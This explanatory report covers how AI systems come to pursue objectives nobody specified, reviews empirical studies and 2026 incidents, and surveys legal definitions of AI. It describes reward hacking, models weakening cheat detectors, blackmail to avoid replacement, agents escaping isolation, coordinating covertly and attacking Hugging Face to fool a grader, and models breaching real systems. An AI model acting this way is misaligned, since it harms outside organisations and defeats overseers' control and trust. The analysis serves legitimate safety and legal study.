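# How law and policy handle AI systems pursuing objectives nobody specified

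## What does it mean for an AI system to pursue an objective nobody specified?

An AI system pursues an objective nobody specified when its behaviour consistently steers toward an outcome that no developer, deployer or user chose. The developer is the body that trains a model or builds a system, and the deployer is the body that puts it to use. Unlike a broken machine, which stops or behaves erratically, such a system keeps working, often skilfully, toward the wrong outcome. This can happen because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out what they will do, and training shapes a system's behaviour without setting its purpose.

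Lawyers care about this because many legal rules depend on what somebody meant to do. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) points out that liability in free speech law, copyright and criminal law often depends on the intention of whoever causes a harm, and that present AI agents have no intentions of the human kind. If liability requires an intention and the system has none, using AI might become a way to escape liability.

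### How training works

A programmer who writes a tax calculator can point to the line that computes the tax, but a deep-learning model has no such line. It passes data through layers of connected nodes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections when the model makes mistakes. Nobody sets these strengths, called weights or parameters, by hand, and large models have billions of them.

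The developer begins with a scoring rule. In supervised learning this is usually a loss function, a number that grows with the error in the model's predictions. In reinforcement learning it is a reward function, a number that the system receives for what it does. Each time the model predicts or acts, the rule produces a score, and an optimisation algorithm makes small changes to the parameters that would have improved that score. Repeating this many times produces a policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions, encoded in the parameters. The procedure does not copy the scoring rule into the policy, so the policy would run exactly as before if someone deleted the reward function after training.

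Chatbots and AI agents (models with tools that let them carry out tasks) are trained in several rounds. Developers first pre-train them on vast amounts of text, then post-train them by rewarding outputs that people prefer or answers that a computer can check. Each round has its own scoring rule, so these systems may have no single function that could be called the specified objective.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, takes the distinction between reward and goal furthest, arguing that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so, and those probably concerned rubbish and need not have concerned the button. A commenter under the essay objected that developers use optimisation precisely to find policies that earn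 a lot of reward. Turner replied that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that reliably accompanies it. The essay covers one family of algorithms and includes little analysis of pre-trained language models, so it cannot rule out systems that do pursue reward. Turner's reply still holds, because when several things occur together in training, a high score is not enough to tell which of them the policy tracks.

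### Why a trained model need not satisfy its training objective

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give the opposite belief a name, the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, and argue that it fails in all realistic conditions. Let L be the loss over every situation the system will meet after deployment. Then, by a standard decomposition,

L(trained model) − L(best possible model) = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error.

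Approximation error occurs because a model of finite size cannot represent every function. Estimation error comes from training on a finite sample instead of the whole world. Optimisation error comes from an algorithm that stops before it finds the best parameters. Because none of these three terms can be negative, the assumption holds only if all of them are zero, and in practice none is.

A non-zero error does not by itself show that a system is pursuing an objective. An image classifier that mislabels one picture in a thousand pursues nothing. Estimation error is the relevant kind because it changes the objective itself. A finite sample does not determine what to do in situations it does not contain, and far more functions fit the sample than fit the world. Maier and colleagues also argue for a principled limit on optimisation. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure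 once it becomes a target, and the mathematical results they cite suggest that optimising a proxy hard can eventually reduce how well the true goal is met, depending on how often the gap between proxy and goal takes extreme values. Nobody can measure that gap in advance because nobody can write down the true goal. Maier and colleagues reasonably treat this ignorance as a reason for caution, but it also means that, for any particular system, this harm remains a conjecture.

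### Three objectives and a warehouse robot

The *intended objective* is what the people responsible for a system want it to do. The *specified objective* is what the training signal actually rewards or the instruction states. The *learned objective* is the outcome the trained system's behaviour tends toward, as inferred by an observer from how the system acts across situations.

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a warehouse robot to carry parcels, rewarding it each time it brings one to a blue bay. In the training building, the blue bay is always beside the loading door. The robot becomes fast and skilled. A customer then installs it in a new building, where the blue bay is at the opposite end of the hall from the loading door. The robot picks up a parcel, steers smoothly around the racks, drives to the loading door and injures a worker standing there.

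| Objective | For the robot | Training building | New building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Bring parcels to the blue bay safely | Achieved | Not achieved |
| Specified (R) | 1 point per parcel at the blue bay | 1 | 0 |
| Learned (R′) | Acts as if it earned 1 point per parcel at the loading door | 1 | 1 |

Nobody wanted the robot to go to the door, and the reward function never rewarded reaching the door as such. The reward function should also have penalised collisions, but that flaw in the specification does not explain why the robot went to the door. A robot with a collision penalty might still have gone there, with fewer collisions on the way.

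### Where the gap opens

When an objective is badly specified, the specified objective differs from the intended one. *Specification gaming*, or reward hacking, means scoring well on the specified objective in a way that defeats the intended one. If the robot's reward came from a scanner that counted parcels entering the bay, the robot might carry one parcel in and out all day. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a formal definition that is easy to meet: a proxy reward is hackable if there is even one pair of policies, A and B, where A scores strictly higher than B on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward.

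In the accident at the loading door, the specified destination was correct, but the system learned a different objective from the one specified. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations even though the specified objective was correct in training.

A system may also adopt an aim because it helps to reach another aim, and this is called an *instrumental subgoal*. A robot cannot deliver parcels on an empty battery, so it might learn to occupy the only charger and lock out other machines, even while it delivers every parcel to the correct bay. Maier and colleagues list self-preservation and acquiring resources among the subgoals that serve almost any final goal. A system can also come to pursue a means as an end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent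 in a game that rewarded it only for opening chests, but when keys became plentiful, the agent still gathered keys it had no use for. People sometimes make the same mistake when they write the reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it.

Researchers use these terms differently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and closely related terms for reward hacking. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates the two because misgeneralization can happen even when the objective is specified correctly. The distinction is worth keeping in law because it affects what evidence an expert witness can find. Reading the reward function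 might reveal a flaw that allows reward hacking, but it would not show that the robot had learned to pursue the door.

Much of the older vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They considered a special case in which the trained network searches through possible plans for ones that score well on an internal criterion. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer and its criterion the mesa-objective, to distinguish it from the base objective used by the training algorithm. Outer alignment means matching the base objective to what the programmers want, and inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. In their example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to seek doors or to seek red things. They also warned against treating everything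 that serves a purpose as an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the optimizing. Later definitions of goal misgeneralization dropped the requirement of an internal search, which Hubinger and colleagues were themselves unsure was needed.

### Goal misgeneralization, stated formally

Let P be the distribution of situations in training and Q the distribution after deployment. A reward function assigns a number to each transition: a state s, an action a and the next state s′. Goal misgeneralization needs two reward functions, R and R′, such that

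R(s, a, s′) = R′(s, a, s′) on the transitions that occur under P, and

R(s, a, s′) ≠ R′(s, a, s′) on many transitions that occur under Q.

The developer trains on R. Because R and R′ give identical scores under P, another million deliveries in the same building would not distinguish them. Which one the policy follows depends on what the network finds easier to learn, and Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn a proxy when it relies on simpler features or brings reward more often. A tall bright opening may well be easier to learn than a patch of blue paint. A strong correlation between R and R′ in training can be enough for the policy to follow R′, even if their scores don't match exactly.

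Langosco and colleagues then define the failure itself. Let τ be the path that the system takes in the new environment. The policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward by R and if, on average,

p(τ | agent) > p(τ | device).

The left side is the probability of that path if something seeking one of a range of possible rewards produced it, and the right side is its probability if a mechanism with no aim did. A robot that makes its way through the racks to the door passes this test, but one that spins in a corner does not. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that the definition never fixes what counts as low reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. If the robot's camera could not pick out blue under the new lamps, they would call it a failure of capability instead.

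The failure therefore requires training varied enough to teach robust skills and a proxy that tracks the reward during training but not later. Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions easy to meet in real tasks, though meeting them does not guarantee the failure. They also found that more varied training makes the failure less frequent. In this example, that would mean moving the blue bay around.

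### Is the goal inside the system?

So far "learned objective" has meant a pattern in behaviour. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) summarises an old philosophical dispute about whether it is more than that. On one view, which the paper traces to Daniel Dennett, people may attribute a goal to a system wherever doing so helps to predict it, as when they speak of a thermostat "trying" to keep a room warm. On the other, which it traces to Jerry Fodor, a system must represent a goal internally to have it. Shah and colleagues side with the first view, and their definition requires neither an internal representation nor a desire.

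Sen Sharma and colleagues looked for goal-like representations inside a coding model and found 122 components whose output encodes the next step of a task before the model begins to write it. Moving that encoding into a program in another language triggered at least part of the same operation in up to 96% of trials. This is good evidence that the model contains something goal-like. But the prompts had listed the steps, so the encoded aims were ones somebody had specified. Blocking the components' access to the task also left the model's performance largely intact.

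Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. A mouse in a maze might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Similarly, the robot might have been seeking the door, the daylight or the noise of trucks, and each goal fits the accident equally well. This is a strong objection to the idea that an expert could identify a system's one true goal, but a weaker objection to describing systems in terms of goals when doing so is useful. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, gave each object in a maze a preference score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would favour for about 90% of the pairs they had held back.

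Relying on behaviour can mislead, because a system with the wrong goal may behave well in a test when good behaviour serves that goal, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns. This is a serious problem for whoever must approve a system before use. A court that hears a case after an injury is better placed, because the behaviour has already happened.

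Legal scholars mostly accept the behavioural sense of "goal" as sufficient, for different reasons. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts already infer intent, including that of corporations, from objective evidence of purpose, and proposes extending this method to AI. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for treating AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without making the system a legal person. Ayres and Balkin prefer to avoid the question of intent and hold AI to objective standards of conduct. All of these are scholarly proposals rather than court holdings. Still, the injured worker's claim seems to depend less on whether the robot represented the door internally than on whether a careful developer would have tried the robot in a second building.

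### The legal terms

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally cognizable harm to persons or property. Tort law lets the injured person sue for compensation, and in the United States it is mostly state law that judges developed case by case. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their work. Whether a robot could take the employee's place is contested, since the rule presupposes a wrongdoer whom the law recognises.

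Negligence is the tort of carelessness. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them is direct enough. The second requirement typically limits liability to injuries the defendant could reasonably anticipate, a limit known as foreseeability. The robot's developer will argue that nobody could have expected an attachment to doors.

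Product liability is a form of strict liability, which means it can apply without proof of carelessness. According to the Congressional Research Service, the plaintiff generally must prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that the product was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused an injury. The worker would argue that the tendency to drive to the door was already in the parameters when the robot left the factory. The seller might answer that the robot did exactly what it should in the building the developer trained it for.

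Mens rea is the state of mind that a legal wrong requires. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, distinguishes four levels. A person acts purposely when causing the result is their "conscious object", and knowingly when they are aware that the result is practically certain. They act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and with criminal negligence when they grossly fail to perceive such a risk. Some torts, such as battery, also require intent. "Conscious object" is hard to apply to a robot under any behavioural account of goals, so a prosecutor would look to the people behind it. A developer who never imagined the problem had no purpose to injure anyone, but one who watched the robot head for the door in a test and shipped it anyway may have been reckless.

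## What evidence shows that AI systems do this?

The clearest demonstrations come from simple video games, where researchers know exactly what they rewarded and can rearrange a level afterwards to see what the agent learned. The evidence from language models is newer and less clear, and since the summer of 2026 it has included real break-ins.

### Game-playing agents

In 2022 Langosco and colleagues presented what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. During training the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles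 well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This is one of the clearest cases of a learned aim, because the reward was correct and there was no prompt to mislead the agent. It is less clear whether the aim was to move right or to reach a tall wall, though further tests favoured moving right. The agent also missed the coin slightly less often than a program blind to coins would have, so the coin still affected its behaviour. The part of the network that chose actions had learned a different proxy from the part that estimated future reward.

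Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins across the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The problem therefore seems easy to fix only if the developer already knows which feature to vary. In a maze where the cheese had always been in the top right corner, however, Langosco and colleagues had to spread it over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the corner.

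Sometimes the training reward fits more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to favour colour over shape even though the reward didn't distinguish between them.

Shah and colleagues collected further examples. One agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties. They also gave a language model a prompt containing worked arithmetic problems in which it had to ask the user for missing values. Given a problem with nothing missing, the model asked a needless question before answering. The misleading pattern in the arithmetic case came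 from the examples in the prompt, not from a reward.

Critics of this work usually object that the researchers built the ambiguity on purpose, in toy worlds. There is also some evidence that better methods help. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent behaved correctly when it kept learning in the rearranged levels, even though it received no reward information there. But that agent needed access to the new levels, and developers do not always have access to the place where a customer will use their system.

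### Language models

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. On a set of questions chosen for the test and unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the training examples showed a user asking for insecure code for a class. The model had therefore learned something broader than writing insecure code, though nobody had rewarded it for that. It is doubtful that this counts as an aim, because hostile answers don't show the model pursuing any particular outcome. The training was also unusual, since few developers would train a product on deliberately bad code.

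In the same year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic tested whether ordinary cheating could have a similar effect. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where those tricks worked. After learning to cheat, the model also misbehaved in other situations. In 12% of trials in one test, it tried to weaken a tool that its users wanted for detecting cheats. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this wider misbehavior, although the model still cheated. In this experiment, specification gaming developed into a learned tendency. The main weakness of the study is that the researchers supplied the tricks and picked tasks they knew to be vulnerable.

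When a model acts against its operators in a simulation, its behavior is easier to attribute to the prompt. In *Agentic Misalignment*, also from 2025, Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model of that time, blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials. The prompt had given the model a goal, a threat to that goal and a means of removing the threat, so the blackmail looks like an instrumental subgoal. Critics object that the scenario was contrived and left the model few other options, but its artificiality may not make the result less worrying. In a variant of the experiment, the same model blackmailed in 55% of the trials where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 7% of those where it wrote that it was probably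 in a test.

All of these studies concern single models. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied groups of agents. The 17 preregistered experiments used 20,111 agents running on six models. Each agent had to write code that would pass a set of tests, including a faulty one that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code merely to get past the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

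Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of one another's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence given only to the teams, which said that any code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and team agents that did not receive it cheated in 4 of 68. Once the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated. Rejecting cheats reduced later cheating but did not end it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. With one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

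This is specification gaming triggered by context. The models' weights never changed, so the experiments cannot show that the models learned a new aim, and it is unclear how long the effect lasts. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference largely disappeared. In networks of 256 agents, where no work was labelled "accepted", cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

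Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The "accepted" label may have acted as permission, but Vaid also considers a more mundane explanation, which is that agents saw code in the record that passed when no honest code could. The behavior also depended on the model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat.

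### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with a longer technical report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research.

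OpenAI had assigned the agents ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task names a software flaw that the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to METR, the instructions made clear that the agent should use only the specified flaw. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the prompt. The agents ran without some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products because the company wanted to measure their full capabilities.

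ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed among themselves.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. Some discovered that they could leave messages on an internal server that supplied software packages, and that flaws in the server let them reach the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR produced these counts, and OpenAI confirmed the 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model, not intended for release, that OpenAI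 had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on the market.

The agents appear to have been trying mostly to fool a grader, not to get the answers. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected a grader to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They then spent most of their effort looking for a way to fool that grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

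METR used AI to sort the reasons that 100 agents wrote down as they joined the attack during its busiest period. Many gave several. Ninety-seven cited getting information about the grader or access to it, 89 cited getting solutions or other agents' records, and 21 cited helping their peers. Some agents ruined their own chance of passing to run an experiment for the group. Many recognised that the attack lay outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote in its reasoning. A few declined to take part. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none did.

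Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of its production servers, took credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company notified law enforcement. The agents also took over a customer's program on the cloud service Modal and used somebody's account at another company for storage. They gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters too, though OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

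OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It had received warnings well before that.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other notes on the internal server during training, and reached the internet through it | Late in the month, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent doing both |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | An alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
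| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI found the compromise, rebuilt the server and restarted the tests |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, then attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intruders and cut off their access |
| 16–17 July | Continued to target OpenAI's internal network | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose model was behind it; OpenAI contacted it as a customer |
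| 19–21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to investigate; it found the link on 20 July and made it public the next day |

According to OpenAI, the people in charge of incident response did not understand in early July what the message board was. The company wrote in its blog post that, in hindsight, some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "could have" in the technical report it published the same day.

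### What kind of failure was it?

The incident was mainly specification gaming, and OpenAI calls it reward hacking. The company wanted to test whether its models could exploit a particular flaw, but the agents sought a passing grade by other means. This description fits imperfectly because breaking into Hugging Face could not have raised any agent's score. The agents were gaming a specification they had wrongly inferred. Internet access, stolen credentials and administrator rights were instrumental subgoals.

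The behaviour may reflect an aim learned in training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating had become more common and that training had then reinforced it. Unauthorised messages between agents had also increased, which OpenAI believes began as a carry-over from training models to work in teams. If so, habits that were rewarded in training persisted in a setting where nobody wanted them, which is close to goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI says only that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed", and the question was outside METR's remit.

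The setting, including messages from other agents, also mattered a great deal. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and software. One agent that had stopped because it lacked authorisation went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board. Vaid's experiments make such influence from other agents plausible, though they involved much milder misconduct.

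Parts of this account remain uncertain. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more text than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of the analysis and found it unreliable. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contain records that the agents had falsified, apparently as small tests of ways to deceive the grader. The investigators could not run new experiments on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. The tally of motives is based on the agents' written reasoning, which can leave out what caused their behaviour.

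### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, a Claude model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation. Three organisations were affected. The models had been looking for a flag hidden in a fictional network. Their prompt described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, had left the machines online.

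Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

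The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found all three incidents within a day, contacted the organisations on 27 July and went public on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything. Irregular was still running its own investigation at that point, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

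Anthropic found no sign that a model was pursuing its own goal, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is mostly persuasive, because the models were looking for the flag they had been told to find, and their prompt contained false information about where they were. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence of unspecified objectives than the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents had escaped their isolation and often recognised that they were out of bounds.

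The explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well. In all four of its runs, the model's reasoning eventually identified the target as real, but it continued. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. Only the research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. This account is Anthropic's assessment of its own conduct, and an outside review by METR was still under discussion when Anthropic published it.

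### What a court could take from this

Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, wrote after Anthropic's announcement that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is "no longer hypothetical". The firm was right to be careful about the pattern, though Meta has since reported a similar incident, according to the Washington Examiner. There is also evidence of this kind of failure beyond these incidents. Researchers have produced goal misgeneralization on demand in games, a second team has reproduced the CoinRun result, and specification gaming appears both in controlled experiments and in developers' accounts of their training. A defendant would therefore have difficulty arguing that trained systems do not behave this way.

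Predicting a particular failure is much harder. Anthropic's six runs were about one in 23,500 of those it reviewed, but at OpenAI more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the attack. The rate depended heavily on circumstances that the developers had not planned and, in OpenAI's case, had not understood. Rankings of models in one setting may not hold in another. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid cites another 2026 study in which its predecessor, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

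OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Like most of the facts above, that estimate comes from the developer. The first lawsuits will test some of these accounts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission was still assessing both companies' answers to its questions in early December. For now, an expert witness could confidently tell a court that trained systems sometimes pursue aims nobody gave them, but would mostly be guessing if asked to predict which system would do so and what aim it would pursue.

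## How do legal definitions of AI treat objectives?

A law on AI applies only to systems that meet its definition. If that definition assumes that people set a system's objectives, the law might not cover a system pursuing an objective nobody set.

Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook that compares legal definitions of AI, sorts nearly all the definitions in existing or proposed law into four families, each derived from a single earlier definition. A few words in one of those earlier definitions can therefore end up in many laws. For example, some current texts keep the inherited phrase "human-defined objectives", while others have dropped it.

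### Why the OECD dropped "human-defined"

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. The Principles described an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In November 2023 the member countries replaced those words with "for explicit or implicit objectives".

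The OECD explains the change by citing a scientific consensus that objectives can be explicit or implicit. An objective is explicit when a developer programs it directly. It may be implicit when a person has written only rules, or when "the system is capable of learning new objectives". The OECD's example of learning is ChatGPT, which acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback on its answers. Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* also attributes the deletion to systems' capacity to learn new objectives. The OECD also wanted its definition to match the rules then taking shape in the EU and Japan, so its members made this change before finishing a wider review of the Principles.

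An explanatory memorandum from the OECD (2024) followed in March. It distinguishes four kinds of objective, which OECD's *What is AI?* sets out and which can overlap in one system:

- The developer encodes an explicit objective, for instance as a function to maximise. Examples include simple classifiers, game-playing systems and reinforcement learning.
- The objective is implicit in rules. A driving system may have a rule to stop at red lights, while the reasons for the rule, such as avoiding accidents, are clear to the designer but are not explicit in the system.
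- The objective is implicit in training data, as when a language model learns to imitate people. Here "the human engineer may not know what objectives are implicit in the data".
- Nobody fully knows the objective in advance, as when a recommender system gradually learns what a user likes.

"Implicit" therefore covers two nearly opposite situations. In the driving example, the designer has a purpose that the system does not represent. In the language-model example, the system may have learned an objective that the engineer doesn't know about. Only the language-model example resembles the problem of unspecified objectives. The recommender system differs from both because it tries to infer what a person wants.

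Goal misgeneralization does not fit neatly anywhere on this list. The OECD would presumably class the CoinRun agent's objective as explicit and human-defined, because the researchers had written a reward for reaching the coin, but that classification would leave out the objective the agent learned. The OECD comes closer to covering learned objectives when it says that some systems can develop "implicit sub-objectives" and sometimes set objectives for other systems.

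Even so, the OECD holds that the setting of objectives "can always be traced back to a human" who began the development. Somebody does always start the training, but that person may not have chosen the objective the system ends up pursuing. The CoinRun researchers trained their agent to reach a coin, and it learned to head for the end of the level instead.

### Which texts still have the phrase

European lawmakers adopted the new wording quickly. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its definition of an AI system, in *Article 3*, has applied since February 2025. Amendments in 2026 changed the article's definition of a safety component and added two categories of smaller company, but did not change the definition of an AI system. The Act's *Recital 12*, an introductory statement that helps courts interpret the law, explains this definition. The European Commission, the EU's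 executive, has also issued guidance, the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, used the OECD's new phrase in its framework convention on AI. The treaty text is available from the Council of the European Union, an EU institution. The Council of Europe's *AI Systems*, part of a handbook, says that countries in the treaty may make the definition more specific in their own law, as long as they do not limit its scope. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code also uses the OECD's phrase, and FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026) reproduces the section as it stood on 1 January.

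The US Congress enacted its definition in January 2021, when the OECD's 2019 wording was still current. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) still contains that wording. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, wrote its own version for its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly publish a vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology* (2022).

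| Text | Version | Words about objectives | "Human-defined"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, original | 2019 | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | Yes, until 2023 |
| OECD, revised | 2023 | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | No |
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Article 3(1) | As amended in 2026 | "for explicit or implicit objectives, infers" | No |
| AI Act, recital 12 (European Commission) | Official text | Objectives "may be different from the intended purpose" | No |
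| Guidelines of the European Commission | July 2025 | Implicit objectives "may be deduced from the behaviour" | No |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 2 | Treaty text | "for explicit or implicit objectives, infers" | No |
| California Civil Code, section 1714.46(a) (FindLaw) | January 2026 | "can, for explicit or implicit objectives, infer" | No |
| U.S. Code, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | 2024 edition | "can, for a given set of human-defined objectives, make predictions" | **Yes** |
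| NIST framework | 1.0, under revision | "can, for a given set of objectives, generate outputs" | No |
| ISO/IEC 22989, clause 3.1.4 | 2022, corrected December 2025 | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | **Yes** |

NIST left "human-defined" out of its definition of AI in January 2023, months before the OECD did. NIST says it adapted the definition from the OECD's 2019 text and ISO/IEC 22989, which both included the phrase. The definition still refers to a "given" set of objectives, which suggests that somebody supplies them. NIST is now revising the AI Risk Management Framework, which contains the definition. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which would not affect the definition.

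The ISO/IEC standard will probably keep the phrase "human-defined objectives" for some time. A draft amendment on generative AI from ISO/IEC (2025) adds terms such as "foundation model" and a passage on aligning AI with human values, but it leaves clause 3.1.4 unchanged. It also defines a generative AI system as a type of AI system, so under the standard a chatbot works for human-defined objectives too. The European edition of the amendment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), has a publication date of March 2027.

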